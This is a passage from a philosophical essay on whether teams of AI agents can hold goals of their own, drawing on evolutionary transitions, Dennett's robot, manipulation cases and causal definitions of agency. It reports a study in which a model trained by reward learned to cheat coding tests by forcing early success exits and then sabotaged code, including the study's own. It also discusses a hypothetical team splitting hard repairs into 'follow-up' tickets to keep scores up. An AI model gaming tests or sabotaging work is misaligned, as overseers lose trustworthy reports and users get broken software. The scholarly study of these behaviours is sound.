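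*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies the comparison with evolutionary transitions to AI more generally. It describes how a higher-level unit gets its parts to cooperate by controlling what they experience. For instance, an animal's cells build a surrounding matrix that organises both support and competition among them. Each coder in the patch team also sees only what the routing code allows, but the company's engineers wrote that code, whereas the cells make the matrix themselves. The paper also observes that parts tend to become simpler during a transition, because simple parts are easier to control. Designers of AI teams face a similar trade-off between capable members and predictable ones.

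Doulcier and colleagues' result suggests that a team's habits are more likely to survive a change of orchestration if they depend on how members respond to each other. A coder that writes long comments whether or not it has teammates is like the simple version of the model. Suppose instead that coders flag doubtful code because the reviewers check flagged code closely, and the reviewers check it closely because the flags are usually right. A team without this habit might also be stable, since flags are pointless if nobody reads them. A temporary rule requiring flags could then lead the team to adopt the habit permanently.

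But a new coder starts with an empty context window, so the team can carry the habit from one job to the next only in its models' training or in what its members write down. Written records might be enough. In the patch example, a coder who finds many tickets labelled "follow-up" on the board may take them as the normal way to handle awkward repairs. Earlier members would then have helped create the conditions that later members adapt to. Bourrat imagines a similar possibility for cells, with dead cells or waste forming a wall around a group, and *Individuality Through Ecology* describes an extension of the scaffolding model in which cells change their environment and the changed environment becomes the scaffold. Removing the company's instructions and score would show whether the board alone could sustain the habit.

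### Teams that software breeds

Some recent systems select among AI teams automatically. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, developed one at Amazon Web Services. They describe each team in a configuration, a structured text that lists its members, the language model, instructions and tools each member uses, and which members pass their output to which others. Their program starts with a pool of teams that people designed, such as groups that debate an answer or take a majority vote. For each new task:

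1. A language model picks several configurations from the pool and adapts them to the task.
2. The program runs these teams and records what every member did.
3. The language model reads the records and produces a new configuration. It either changes one kind of component in one team, such as the instructions or the connections, or combines two teams by keeping one's connections and mixing their members' instructions, models and tools.
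4. The program runs the new team and scores it, and steps 3 and 4 repeat a set number of times.
5. The best-scoring team supplies the answer and joins the pool. A summary of what worked goes into a memory that the program consults on similar tasks.

The score is a rating by another language model, which does not have the correct answers, minus a penalty for text processed and time taken. The method solved 58.7% of a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 48.2% for EvoAgent, an earlier method that evolves individual agents. When Hu and colleagues ran their method without carrying anything over between tasks, it still beat every rival they tested, so inheritance between tasks can't explain the whole advantage.

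This is close to ecological scaffolding in form, since the teams vary, the better ones are more likely to have successors, and the successors resemble them. But the biological models are meant to explain how cooperation and coordination arise at all, whereas here people designed the original teams to cooperate and selection refined what they had designed. Hu and colleagues note that their operations tend to preserve this cooperation, and they did not consider members with conflicting goals.

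Many automatic methods have less inheritance than this. The version of EvoAgent tested in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) starts from scratch on every task and keeps no instructions, answers or scores. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of self-improving language-model teams, methods that maintain a population or search a tree of alternatives are the least adopted.

*CORAL* (2026) makes a different criticism, that in most evolutionary systems that use language models, the model doesn't choose what to explore next. A fixed rule picks the parents, and the software prompts a model for a variation on them. In CORAL, the agents choose what to explore. On the degrees view this is a step towards endogenization, because the agents do part of the work that the outside procedure used to do. It is a small step, because choosing what to try is still far from choosing what counts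 as success.

### Where the comparison fails

The teams in these systems do not reproduce. Hu and colleagues' program copies configurations, and the team that a configuration describes exists only while it works on a task and does nothing to produce its successor. The configuration is also largely a written form of the orchestration, so when selection improves it over many tasks, most of the improvement accumulates in the orchestration, which designers normally provide.

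Ordinary company teams are even further from reproducing. The engineers in the patch example replace one set of prompts with another, and nothing resembles a population of teams with parents and offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, similarly describes current language models as persisting without descendants, though improvements build up as their makers retrain and update them.

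Designers also select with foresight. Mutations in the biological models are random, while the language model in Hu and colleagues' system reads the records, looks for the main weakness and writes a change to fix it. This weakens the argument from hysteresis. A coordinated population in Doulcier and colleagues' model resists small mutations because each would make it slightly worse off. Engineers can rewrite every prompt in a morning, which may take a team straight across that barrier in either direction. A habit that survived random variation might not survive such rewrites, so a team would need much greater resilience to keep a purpose against its designers' wishes. Habits that come from the model's training would be harder for the company's engineers to remove, especially if another company trained the model.

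A unit of selection need not have goals. The yellow communities were units of selection, but they had no goal of being yellow. Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, though it belongs to a long line of reproducing plants. He does count his bottle-lifting robot, which has no offspring. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, draws the same distinction for combinations of humans and AI. A group can become an evolutionary individual without becoming a single thinker, as many biological collectives have, and its parts can come to think in a more integrated way without forming a new unit of selection.

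Defenders of the degrees view can respond by keeping endogenization and dropping the requirement of selection. Agency would then depend on whether the team itself keeps its beliefs accurate, organises its work and holds to its goals, however it came to do so. Evolution would be an example of outside support being replaced from within, and the table of supports would apply to AI teams that never reproduce.

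This version faces an objection from the instrument view. A self-driving car takes over steering, braking and route-finding from its owner and still goes where the owner tells it. A team could likewise take over its membership, division of work and memory entirely and only become a better instrument. Taking over the standard of success is different, because it changes what the team is working towards. So the kinds of support do not add up to a single score, and a team that managed nearly all of them could still be pursuing someone else's goal. Someone who accepts degrees of agency in the minimal sense can agree, since an agent may have been given its goals, but would need a further argument to show that those goals had become the agent's own.

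### When a tool becomes part of an individual

Rainey's own writing on AI is about people combined with AI, not teams of AI agents. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence between humans and AI could produce an evolutionary transition. They compare this to the merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

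In 2026 Rainey considered how something a line of organisms produces, such as a tool, might become part of the organisms themselves, which he calls an autogenic transition. For this to happen, the combination of organism and product must have its own line of parents and offspring, so that combinations vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Most tools never meet this criterion. Hammers and language, for example, have changed human evolution without creating a new unit that reproduces. Rainey distinguishes three ways in which AI might develop.

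| Route | What happens | Does the human–AI combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | Systems that people retrain and update change the conditions of human life | No, the AI acts only as a scaffold |
| Reproducing AI | AI systems form their own lines of descent and become partners of humans | It could, if the partnership became stable |
| Inherited AI | Children reliably receive AI systems copied from their parents' | Yes |

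For the last route, Rainey suggested in 2023 that a law could require every person to have an AI device and pass its contents to their children. Human genes would not need to change. Parents already pass devices to their children with apps and information on them, though so far only by custom. Rainey thinks AI differs from a hammer because it learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other quickly.

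Rainey told the Max Planck Society, for *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), that evolutionary theory can help distinguish a tool from a partner, and a partner from a component of a new individual. He does not predict that a transition will happen. His argument does support the conclusion that starting out as someone's tool does not fix what an AI team can become. This agrees with the reply to the instrument view that the origin of a purpose does not determine who has it now. His argument also provides a definite test of evolutionary individuality, which today's AI teams fail.

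It does not follow that a team is an agent, or that passing the test would make it one. The combination Rainey describes includes people. If such a combination became an individual, the AI would be a part of it, as a mitochondrion is part of a cell. The people would not necessarily be in charge, either. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made the AI.

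Rainey's example of a business comes closest to the teams of AI agents that companies run. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally reproduce. He suggests that AI could change this if a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions became software that someone could copy into a new setting, where it would recruit staff. The copies would resemble the original company, and competition could favour those that spread most reliably. Whether staff kept their jobs might then depend partly on how well they followed the AI's routines.

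For the patch team, this would mean copying its configuration, its memory and the company's procedures together to start new companies. The engineers now outside the team would work inside the same unit as the AI agents. They might still write the prompts, but competition between the copied companies would influence which prompts lasted, and an engineer's wishes would only partly determine what the software did.

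## Whether a goal supplied from outside can be the team's own

Most of the patch team's goals came from outside it, from the clinics and the company's engineers. Defenders of all four positions can accept this, but they draw different conclusions. On the instrument view, these are derived goals, which a system has only because someone else gave them to it or uses it to pursue them. Pettit, by contrast, counts his bottle-lifting robot as an agent even though engineers chose its only goal.

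### Where the team ends

To say that a goal came from outside, one first has to say where the team ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without making several choices beforehand, which together they call a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency largely from the enactivist definition of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each requires a choice:

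1. A boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
2. The system is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball hits it. In a formal causal model, the result can depend on which variables the researcher included.
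3. The system has goals. An observer can find a goal for anything, since a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of a 20-degree room. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
4. The system adapts. A fixed rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

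Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. For the patch team, the choice of boundary alone makes a large difference.

If the team includes the lead model, the coders, the reviewers, the ticket board and the routing code, the clinics' request comes from outside the team but the five tickets come from inside. If the team consists only of the coders and reviewers, and the lead model and routing code control it, each ticket is an order from outside. That smaller team never had the goal of sending reminders on time, because none of its members has read the clinics' letter.

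| | Lead model and routing code are parts of the team | Lead model and routing code control the team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reminders by Monday | A goal from outside, which the team turns into a plan | A goal that never reaches the team |
| The five tickets | The team's own subgoals | Orders from a controller |
| Holding back blocked tickets | The team regulates its own work | A barrier in the team's surroundings |
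| "Follow-up" tickets | A fault in how the team carries out its plan | A change the team makes to its orders |
| The score | Outside | Outside |

Under the second boundary, the team has fewer goals, but its "follow-up" habit looks more independent because the coders are working around a plan imposed from outside the team.

Some boundaries can be better than others even if the answer depends on the frame. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but once we choose, there is a right answer. Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A candidate they mention, which follows from Dennett's work, is to pick the frame that best predicts or explains what happens.

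By that standard, the lead model belongs inside the team. It is a language-model agent like the coders, and the tickets' contents can't be explained without it. The routing code is harder to place. It looks like part of the surroundings, since only the engineers rewrite it and it does not learn from the jobs it handles. But an observer who leaves it out may credit the coders with patience for waiting on blocked tickets, when the software gives them no alternative.

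Both boundaries leave the clinics' request and the score outside the team. A third boundary could include the engineers and their weekly review, which would make the score internal, but that system would be the software company rather than its AI team. As long as the team contains only AI agents and their software, some of its goals come from outside, so it matters whether such goals can still be its own.

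### Dennett's robot

Dennett argued in the 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" that a purpose can be an agent's own even if it came from outside. In extracts hosted by Rutgers, he starts with an ordinary derived purpose, that of a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. The detector enters a certain physical state whenever a US quarter goes in. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa matches the US quarter in weight, size and material. The detector works as before, but a US quarter now counts as a fake. What the detector is for, and therefore what counts as a mistake, depends entirely on the people who use it.

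The essay's next example is a far more capable machine, which Dennett (1995) describes again at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way to live that long is to be frozen in a capsule. If you leave the capsule in a fixed place, someone may build a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot to carry it, with sensors to find energy and avoid danger.

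You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people's robots will compete with it for energy, and it must judge when to cooperate with them. It will form secondary goals that you cannot predict, because otherwise you would have built in the right responses. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may harm you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

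Someone who thinks that artifacts have only derived purposes must say that you, asleep in the capsule, are the source of everything the robot wants, however far it drifts. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and points out that the same reasoning would make your own purposes really those of your genes. People are in the robot's situation because, as Richard Dawkins described them, our bodies are survival machines for genes that cannot act quickly enough to protect themselves.

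One can respond by accepting either that human purposes are derived too or that a sufficiently capable artifact has purposes as real as ours. Dennett stressed the first in 1987, writing that "our own intentionality is exactly like that of the robot", and recommended the second in 1995. The two responses are compatible if a purpose can come from elsewhere and still be real, as Dennett believed.

The argument answers one objection to saying that an AI team's goal is its own, but it gives no positive reason to say so. Dennett's robot qualifies as having its own goals because it protects itself, meets new problems over a long life and revises its aims. He contrasts it with plants, since we can explain every pattern in their behaviour by regarding them simply as survival machines. Similarly, most of what the patch team does makes complete sense if we regard it as a means of repairing the clinics'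 software. The "follow-up" habit does not, so it is the one place in the example where client centrism might leave something out.

### Replies from defenders of original purposes

The philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor hold that human minds have purposes and meanings of their own, while those of machines are only borrowed. According to Dennett, they concede that someone could build a robot like Dennett's and deny only that its mental states would be genuine.

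Fred Dretske took a position in between. He thought people could create an artifact that acquired original intentionality through its own dealings with the world, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. Dennett objects that no particular moment marks the change, and that an engineer could produce the same structure that experience would have produced. He thinks it matters more whether the system can respond flexibly to whatever new situations arise, though he grants that a record of having taught itself something is good evidence of this ability.

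Another reply is to challenge the comparison between designers and evolution. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, expressed surprise that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, since biologists do not dispute that natural selection shaped bodies in the interests of genes. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, does not dispute the biology, but denies that natural selection makes human purposes derived.

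Nanay argues that a purpose is derived only if the designer's work is enough to explain it. Avoiding coffee spills partly explains why your shirt is white, but the shirt's colour is not derived from your carefulness. A corkscrew's function is derived, because someone designed it to open bottles and that is enough to explain why it has that function.

Natural selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours. To explain the function of your heart in the same way, one has to say that it is the same type of thing as theirs, and Nanay considers three ways of doing so:

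- Hearts might be whatever has the function of pumping blood. But function is what the explanation was supposed to explain, so this is circular.
- Hearts might share a shape or structure. But fish, amphibians and people have quite different hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Hearts might share a line of descent through copied genes. But an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg also share one, and a wing is not a foreleg. Separating them requires asking what selection favoured each for, which brings function back in.

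Nanay concludes that a programmer's design explains a computer's purposes more completely than natural selection explains ours. He adds that this does not show that computers cannot think or that their intentionality differs from ours.

His argument assumes a programmer who decided what each calculation was for, but nobody decided what most of a language model's tendencies are for. The engineers' design explains why the coders' job is to repair reminders, but not why the coders split the awkward repairs. By Nanay's own standard, that tendency is not derived from anyone, so his defence of original human purposes leaves room for undesigned tendencies in AI systems. But an undesigned tendency, such as a door's tendency to creak, need not be a goal.

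### Manipulated people

Philosophers of free will have argued about a similar problem, in which someone else arranges for a person to want something. Derk Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001) presents four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment with a radio-like device and produce his selfish reasoning.
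2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and have not intervened since.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum selfish when he was a child.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum, but the world is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature settle everything he does.

In every case Plum acts on his own desires, approves of them on reflection and could respond to good reasons to behave differently. Many compatibilists, who think that people can be free in a deterministic world, regard such a person as responsible. Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility, so we must also excuse him in the fourth.

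Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) raises the problem with a simpler example. In a deterministic world, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will, thirty years later, think carefully, decide that a certain act is best and perform it. She never intervenes again. If he is not responsible for the act, it is hard to see why anyone else in that world is responsible for theirs. Mele presents this as a challenge to compatibilists and does not claim that it refutes them.

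Compatibilists have two standard answers. Some say that a person's history matters. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, hold that to be responsible, people must make their decision-making process their own by coming to regard themselves as the source of what they do. Others say that only the present structure of the person's mind matters. For Harry Frankfurt, someone who wholeheartedly identifies with a desire is responsible for acting on it, wherever it came from.

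List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is closer to the second answer. For free will, he requires that an agent act on its beliefs and goals, have alternatives to choose from, and have mental states that make the difference to what it does. He does not require that it control everything that formed its character, since no judge requires that of a defendant.

All these arguments concern responsible agency. Plum is an agent in the minimal sense in every version, because his beliefs and desires lead him to kill. Even if Pereboom is right to excuse him, that does not show that he had no goal. Likewise, even if engineers shaped everything about the patch team, it could still be an agent in the minimal sense.

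The disagreement over history and structure does, however, affect whose goal something is. If history matters, a goal belongs to a team only if the team came to have it in the right way. Dretske's position is of this kind, as is the idea that endogenization makes a goal a team's own. On such views, a habit that earlier coders established through the board would be a better candidate than an instruction in the prompt. If only present structure matters, an instruction that engineers added on Friday could be the team's own goal by Saturday, provided that it then organises what the team does, but the team could lose that goal just as quickly.

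### Designing once and steering throughout

The difference between Pereboom's first two cases matters a great deal to whether Plum is an instrument, though Pereboom treats it as irrelevant to blame. In the first case, the neuroscientists could change their minds halfway through the crime and make Plum walk away. In the second, they finished their work long ago and can no longer intervene. Dennett's sleeper is in the same position as the neuroscientists in the second case. Dennett compares the sleeper to the engineers in Houston, who had to give the Viking spacecraft autonomy because it was too far away to control in detail.

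Knowing whether someone keeps steering a system or only designed it once is not enough to determine whether it is an instrument. Nobody steers a landmine after burying it, but it is still an instrument. A trainee surgeon may follow an experienced colleague's directions at every step without being a mere instrument, because the trainee also wants to save the patient. It also matters whether the system can correct its own course towards a goal, and whether its goal still changes when someone else's does.

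| System | Corrects its own course? | Who can change its goal while it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | Nobody |
| Plum under radio control | Only as the neuroscientists direct | The neuroscientists, at any moment |
| Dennett's robot | Yes | Other robots, perhaps, but not the sleeping owner |
| Patch team | Mostly, within a job | The company's engineers, by rewriting prompts |

The landmine has no goal of its own because it cannot pursue one. Plum under radio control can pursue goals, but his goals follow the neuroscientists' so closely that he is their instrument. Velasquez, who traced an act to whoever forms the intention and carries it out, would find this Plum an easier case than the robot.

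List quotes the ethicist Sven Nyholm as arguing that automated systems do not act on their own, because people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do. List answers that a system waiting for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant until something wakes it. He adds that a system can act independently for long stretches, such as a drone that watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody listed in advance. List seems right about initiation, since an emergency plumber also waits for a call and is still an agent. Supervision and management are stronger evidence of dependence, because they let people keep adjusting the goal.

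Real teams involve both design and steering, since Carlini and OpenAI's researchers both set up their agents' work and redirected it partway through. Whether the lead model steers the patch team from outside again depends on where we draw the team's boundary. If the lead model is a member, the team is controlling itself when the lead model hands out tickets; otherwise, something else is controlling the team.

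Many human agents can also be redirected. Kendy Hess, whom List cites, argues that corporations act from reasons and motives of their own, even though they can look like puppets controlled by outsiders. An employee whose manager changes her task every morning still has goals that the manager did not set, and she can refuse or resign because of them. Whether the patch team is more like her than like Plum depends on whether it has any goals that the engineers cannot simply rewrite. Goals from prompts do not qualify, but goals from training might, because the company's engineers cannot edit them directly.

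### A reward is not yet a goal

Training by reward directly changes a system's behaviour, though it is often described as giving the system a goal. The system tries something, a program assigns a number to the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that actions that received high numbers become more likely. The procedure doesn't require the model to represent the number or want it. Natural selection worked in a similar way when it favoured people who left more descendants. It produced hunger and sexual desire, but many people who feel both use contraception to avoid having children.

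Several goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. The patch team's score rises when tickets close and stay closed. A coder that aimed to repair faults, one that aimed to close tickets and one that aimed to keep its own ticket free of complaints would all handle an easy repair the same way. They would differ only on awkward repairs, so if training contained mostly easy ones, the reward would not determine which goal the model learned.

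A system's past behaviour alone often cannot show which goal it had. Abel and colleagues cite a classical result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since a system that gains nothing from any choice has no reason to choose differently. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the same point about agents, and adds that such a description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. To find out which goal a system has, one has to see what it does when circumstances change.

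The parts of a system also don't have to share the goal that the whole seems to pursue. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss actor–critic methods, a common way to train by reward. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither is maximising the reward itself, yet together they seem to do so. An engineer who checked only the members of a team could therefore miss a goal that appeared in the team's behaviour.

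In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed how far a learned tendency can depart from the intended one. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, on real coding exercises from the company, rewarding it when the tests passed.

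The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations that had little to do with passing tests, although no one had rewarded it for doing so. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, when used as a coding agent, tried to sabotage software, including the code for the study itself. When the researchers ran the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in the exercises, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

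The reward and the cheating that earned it were the same in both versions, but what else the model learned depended on how the prompt framed the cheating. This is strong evidence that specifying a reward does not specify a goal, but weaker evidence that the model acquired a goal of its own, since a collection of harmful tendencies need not form a single goal. The researchers also gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, which made the result easier to produce.

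Training caused a tendency like this, so in one sense it came from outside. But nobody intended the model to have it or uses the model to pursue it, so it is not a derived goal. If it also led the model to find new means when the old ones failed, there would be a good case for calling it the model's own.

A goal that came from training alone would not be the team's own, because training is stored in the model's weights, and every copy carries those weights, including copies that work alone. In the patch example, a coder working alone repairs the whole fault, so training cannot by itself explain why the coders in the team do not. Something about working in the team must contribute, such as being able to leave the hard part on a board where another member might pick it up. To belong to the team, a goal would have to depend on connections like this between members, as well as on what each of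 them learned before joining.

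## A causal test for agency at the level of the team

Many goals can fit the same past behaviour, so to find out a team's goal, we have to change its circumstances and see how it responds. Researchers, most of them at DeepMind, turned this idea into a formal definition of an agent, and others have since extended the definition to groups. The extended definition makes precise the claim that a team is an agent in addition to its members being agents.

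### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

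The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If someone swaps the two probabilities for the cheese, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

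For the test to work, the mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese after the mouse has set off, and the mouse goes the wrong way, that is no evidence against its being an agent.

Two further checks separate goals from other influences. The first cuts the action off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer made any difference to where it ended up, a mouse that moved to get the cheese would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location, and one that still responded would be showing a reflex. The second cuts an outcome off from whatever follows from it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from these checks finds every decision and the goal behind it,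 assuming that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every part of the system.

An engineer could test the patch team's "follow-up" habit in a similar way, by changing the ticket board so that opening a follow-up ticket reopens the original one, and telling the coders about the change. If the coders kept splitting awkward repairs as before, the habit would not be a means of getting tickets closed. If they stopped, getting tickets closed would have been at least part of the reason for the habit.

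### When the designer would make the change

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt and keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make a similar argument about systems trained by reward. The learned policy usually stays fixed after training, so it is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

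This supports the instrument view in some cases, which we can recognise by finding out where the adaptation happens. Suppose the company's release system starts rejecting any patch that changes more than three files. If the lead model reads the error and writes smaller tickets, the team has adapted. If every job fails until an engineer rewrites the prompts, the system that adapted includes the engineer, and the agent is something closer to the software company. Real projects contain both kinds of adjustment. Carlini's agents got past many bugs on their own, but when all 16 got stuck on the same one, Carlini changed the test setup.

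Language models are harder to classify than thermostats. A model's weights do not change while it works, so it can look like a fixed policy produced by training. But it can read about a change and act differently in its next step. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation happens at different speeds. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They place language models among the most adaptable agents, because people can teach them things in a prompt.

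Whether a language model adapts therefore depends on what counts as its policy. A new prompt can change the policy if that means how the model handles a certain kind of job, given what it currently knows about the consequences, but not if it means the whole rule that turns any text into a reply. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the same difficulty more generally. The procedure in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* treats some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, but the paper does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. A researcher can describe the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them.

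The narrower meaning of "policy" seems better here. Under the broader one, a person's responses to every possible experience could also be described as a single rule that never changes, and nobody would conclude that people don't adapt. Under the narrower meaning, though, a team's response to a change can count for or against its agency only if the team learns of the change, and in an orchestrated team the routing code determines which members do.

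### One decision-maker in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a detailed model of a group in which each member makes its own choices, then look for a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces several members. They count the group as a collective agent if that decision-maker rationally pursues some goal and the simpler model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed system.

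The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. Comparing them requires two translations. The first, τ, turns what the members do into what the group does. In the patch team, it might turn eight agents' edits and approvals into "released" or "held back". The second, ω, turns a change to the detailed model into a change to the simpler one.

Let *L*(*y*) be the set of results that the detailed model allows after an intervention *y*. Each result is a probability distribution over outcomes when the policies have settled, so that each is a proper response to the others. Let *H* be the same for the simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

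τ(*L*(*y*)) = *H*(ω(*y*))

for every intervention *y* that ω translates, including no intervention at all. In other words, intervening in the detailed system and then summarising the results must give the same answer as making the matching change in the simpler model. The abstraction is "strong" if, in addition, every possible setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed system.

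In the simpler model, a decision-maker is an agent relative to a goal and a standard of rationality if, in every circumstance, it adopts a policy that the standard permits for that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response as the standard, which requires a policy to give the highest expected payoff given everyone else's policies. Every decision-maker counts as an agent relative to a goal that values all outcomes equally, so they also define a non-trivial agent, whose policy must differ between at least two circumstances.

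The definition does not require the members to share a goal or know about each other. It also covers parts of a group, so five members of a team might form a collective agent even if the whole team does not.

### An actor, a critic and the reward

In actor–critic training, the actor follows the critic's ratings and the critic predicts the reward. Together they pursue a reward that neither maximises alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested without proof that a model with one agent also describes the pair correctly, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved it.

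A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the actor can take action 0, which leads to a good state with probability 0.25 and otherwise to a bad one, or action 1, which leads to the good state with probability 0.75. The reward arrives with probability 0.2 in the bad state and 0.8 in the good one. To predict accurately, the critic must rate action 0 at 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 and action 1 at 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the actor takes action 1.

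If the rewards of the two states are swapped, the critic has reason to revise its ratings to 0.65 and 0.35, and the actor switches to action 0. The actor responds only to the critic, so it would still take action 1 if the ratings stayed the same. A single decision-maker who cared only about the reward would also take action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it. The proof shows that the team's choices match the single decision-maker's for every combination of the four probabilities.

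The result matters for safety because a standard analysis of the actor and the critic would suggest that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though the pair plainly has one.

However, the simpler model leaves out the critic. If someone installed a critic that always rated action 0 highest, the actor would take action 0 whatever the reward, and the simpler model cannot represent that change. It predicts correctly when the world or the reward changes, but not when the connections inside the system change. Similarly, a one-agent model of the patch team might predict what the team does when the clinics ask for something else, but not what it does when an engineer rewrites the routing code.

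### Why a shared payoff is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which members want exactly the same thing but do not form a collective agent. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent chooses 1** | 0 | 2 |

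Suppose each agent makes its best response to what the other is doing. Both choosing 1 is stable, because neither gains by switching. Both choosing 0 is also stable, because an agent that switched alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. A single decision-maker who picked both numbers would always choose 1 and 1. The detailed model therefore allows two results and the simpler model allows only one, so the simpler model is not an abstraction of the detailed one, and the pair is not a collective agent of this kind.

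The answer changes if each agent expects the other to respond to its choice and foresees that response correctly. Choosing 0 would lead the other agent to choose 0, for a payoff of 1, and choosing 1 would lead it to choose 1, for a payoff of 2. Both agents now choose 1, as the single decision-maker would, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality. It leads both agents to choose 1 because that matching pair has the higher payoff. If both matching pairs had the same payoff, the agents could not choose between them by foresight alone.

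Kenton and colleagues' earlier procedure does not draw this distinction. When a human and a robot assistant work towards one goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake that later work should correct. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version, the result depends on whether the members' choices combine as one agent's would.

Giving every member of an AI team the same reward is therefore not enough to turn the team into an agent. Two coders might both keep using an old date format because each sees the other using it, although both would score better if both switched to a new one. Copies of the same model may predict each other's choices better than unrelated agents can, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention such copies as a reason to study other kinds of rationality. A lead model could also remove the worse outcome by telling both coders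 to use the new format. The pair might then behave as one agent, but because of the lead model's instruction rather than the coders' understanding of each other.

### Countries as agents under three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a one-agent description works when it is only approximate. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country will pollute. Every citizen gains from their own country's pollution, at an increasing cost, and suffers from the world's total. The researchers then reduced citizens' gains from pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

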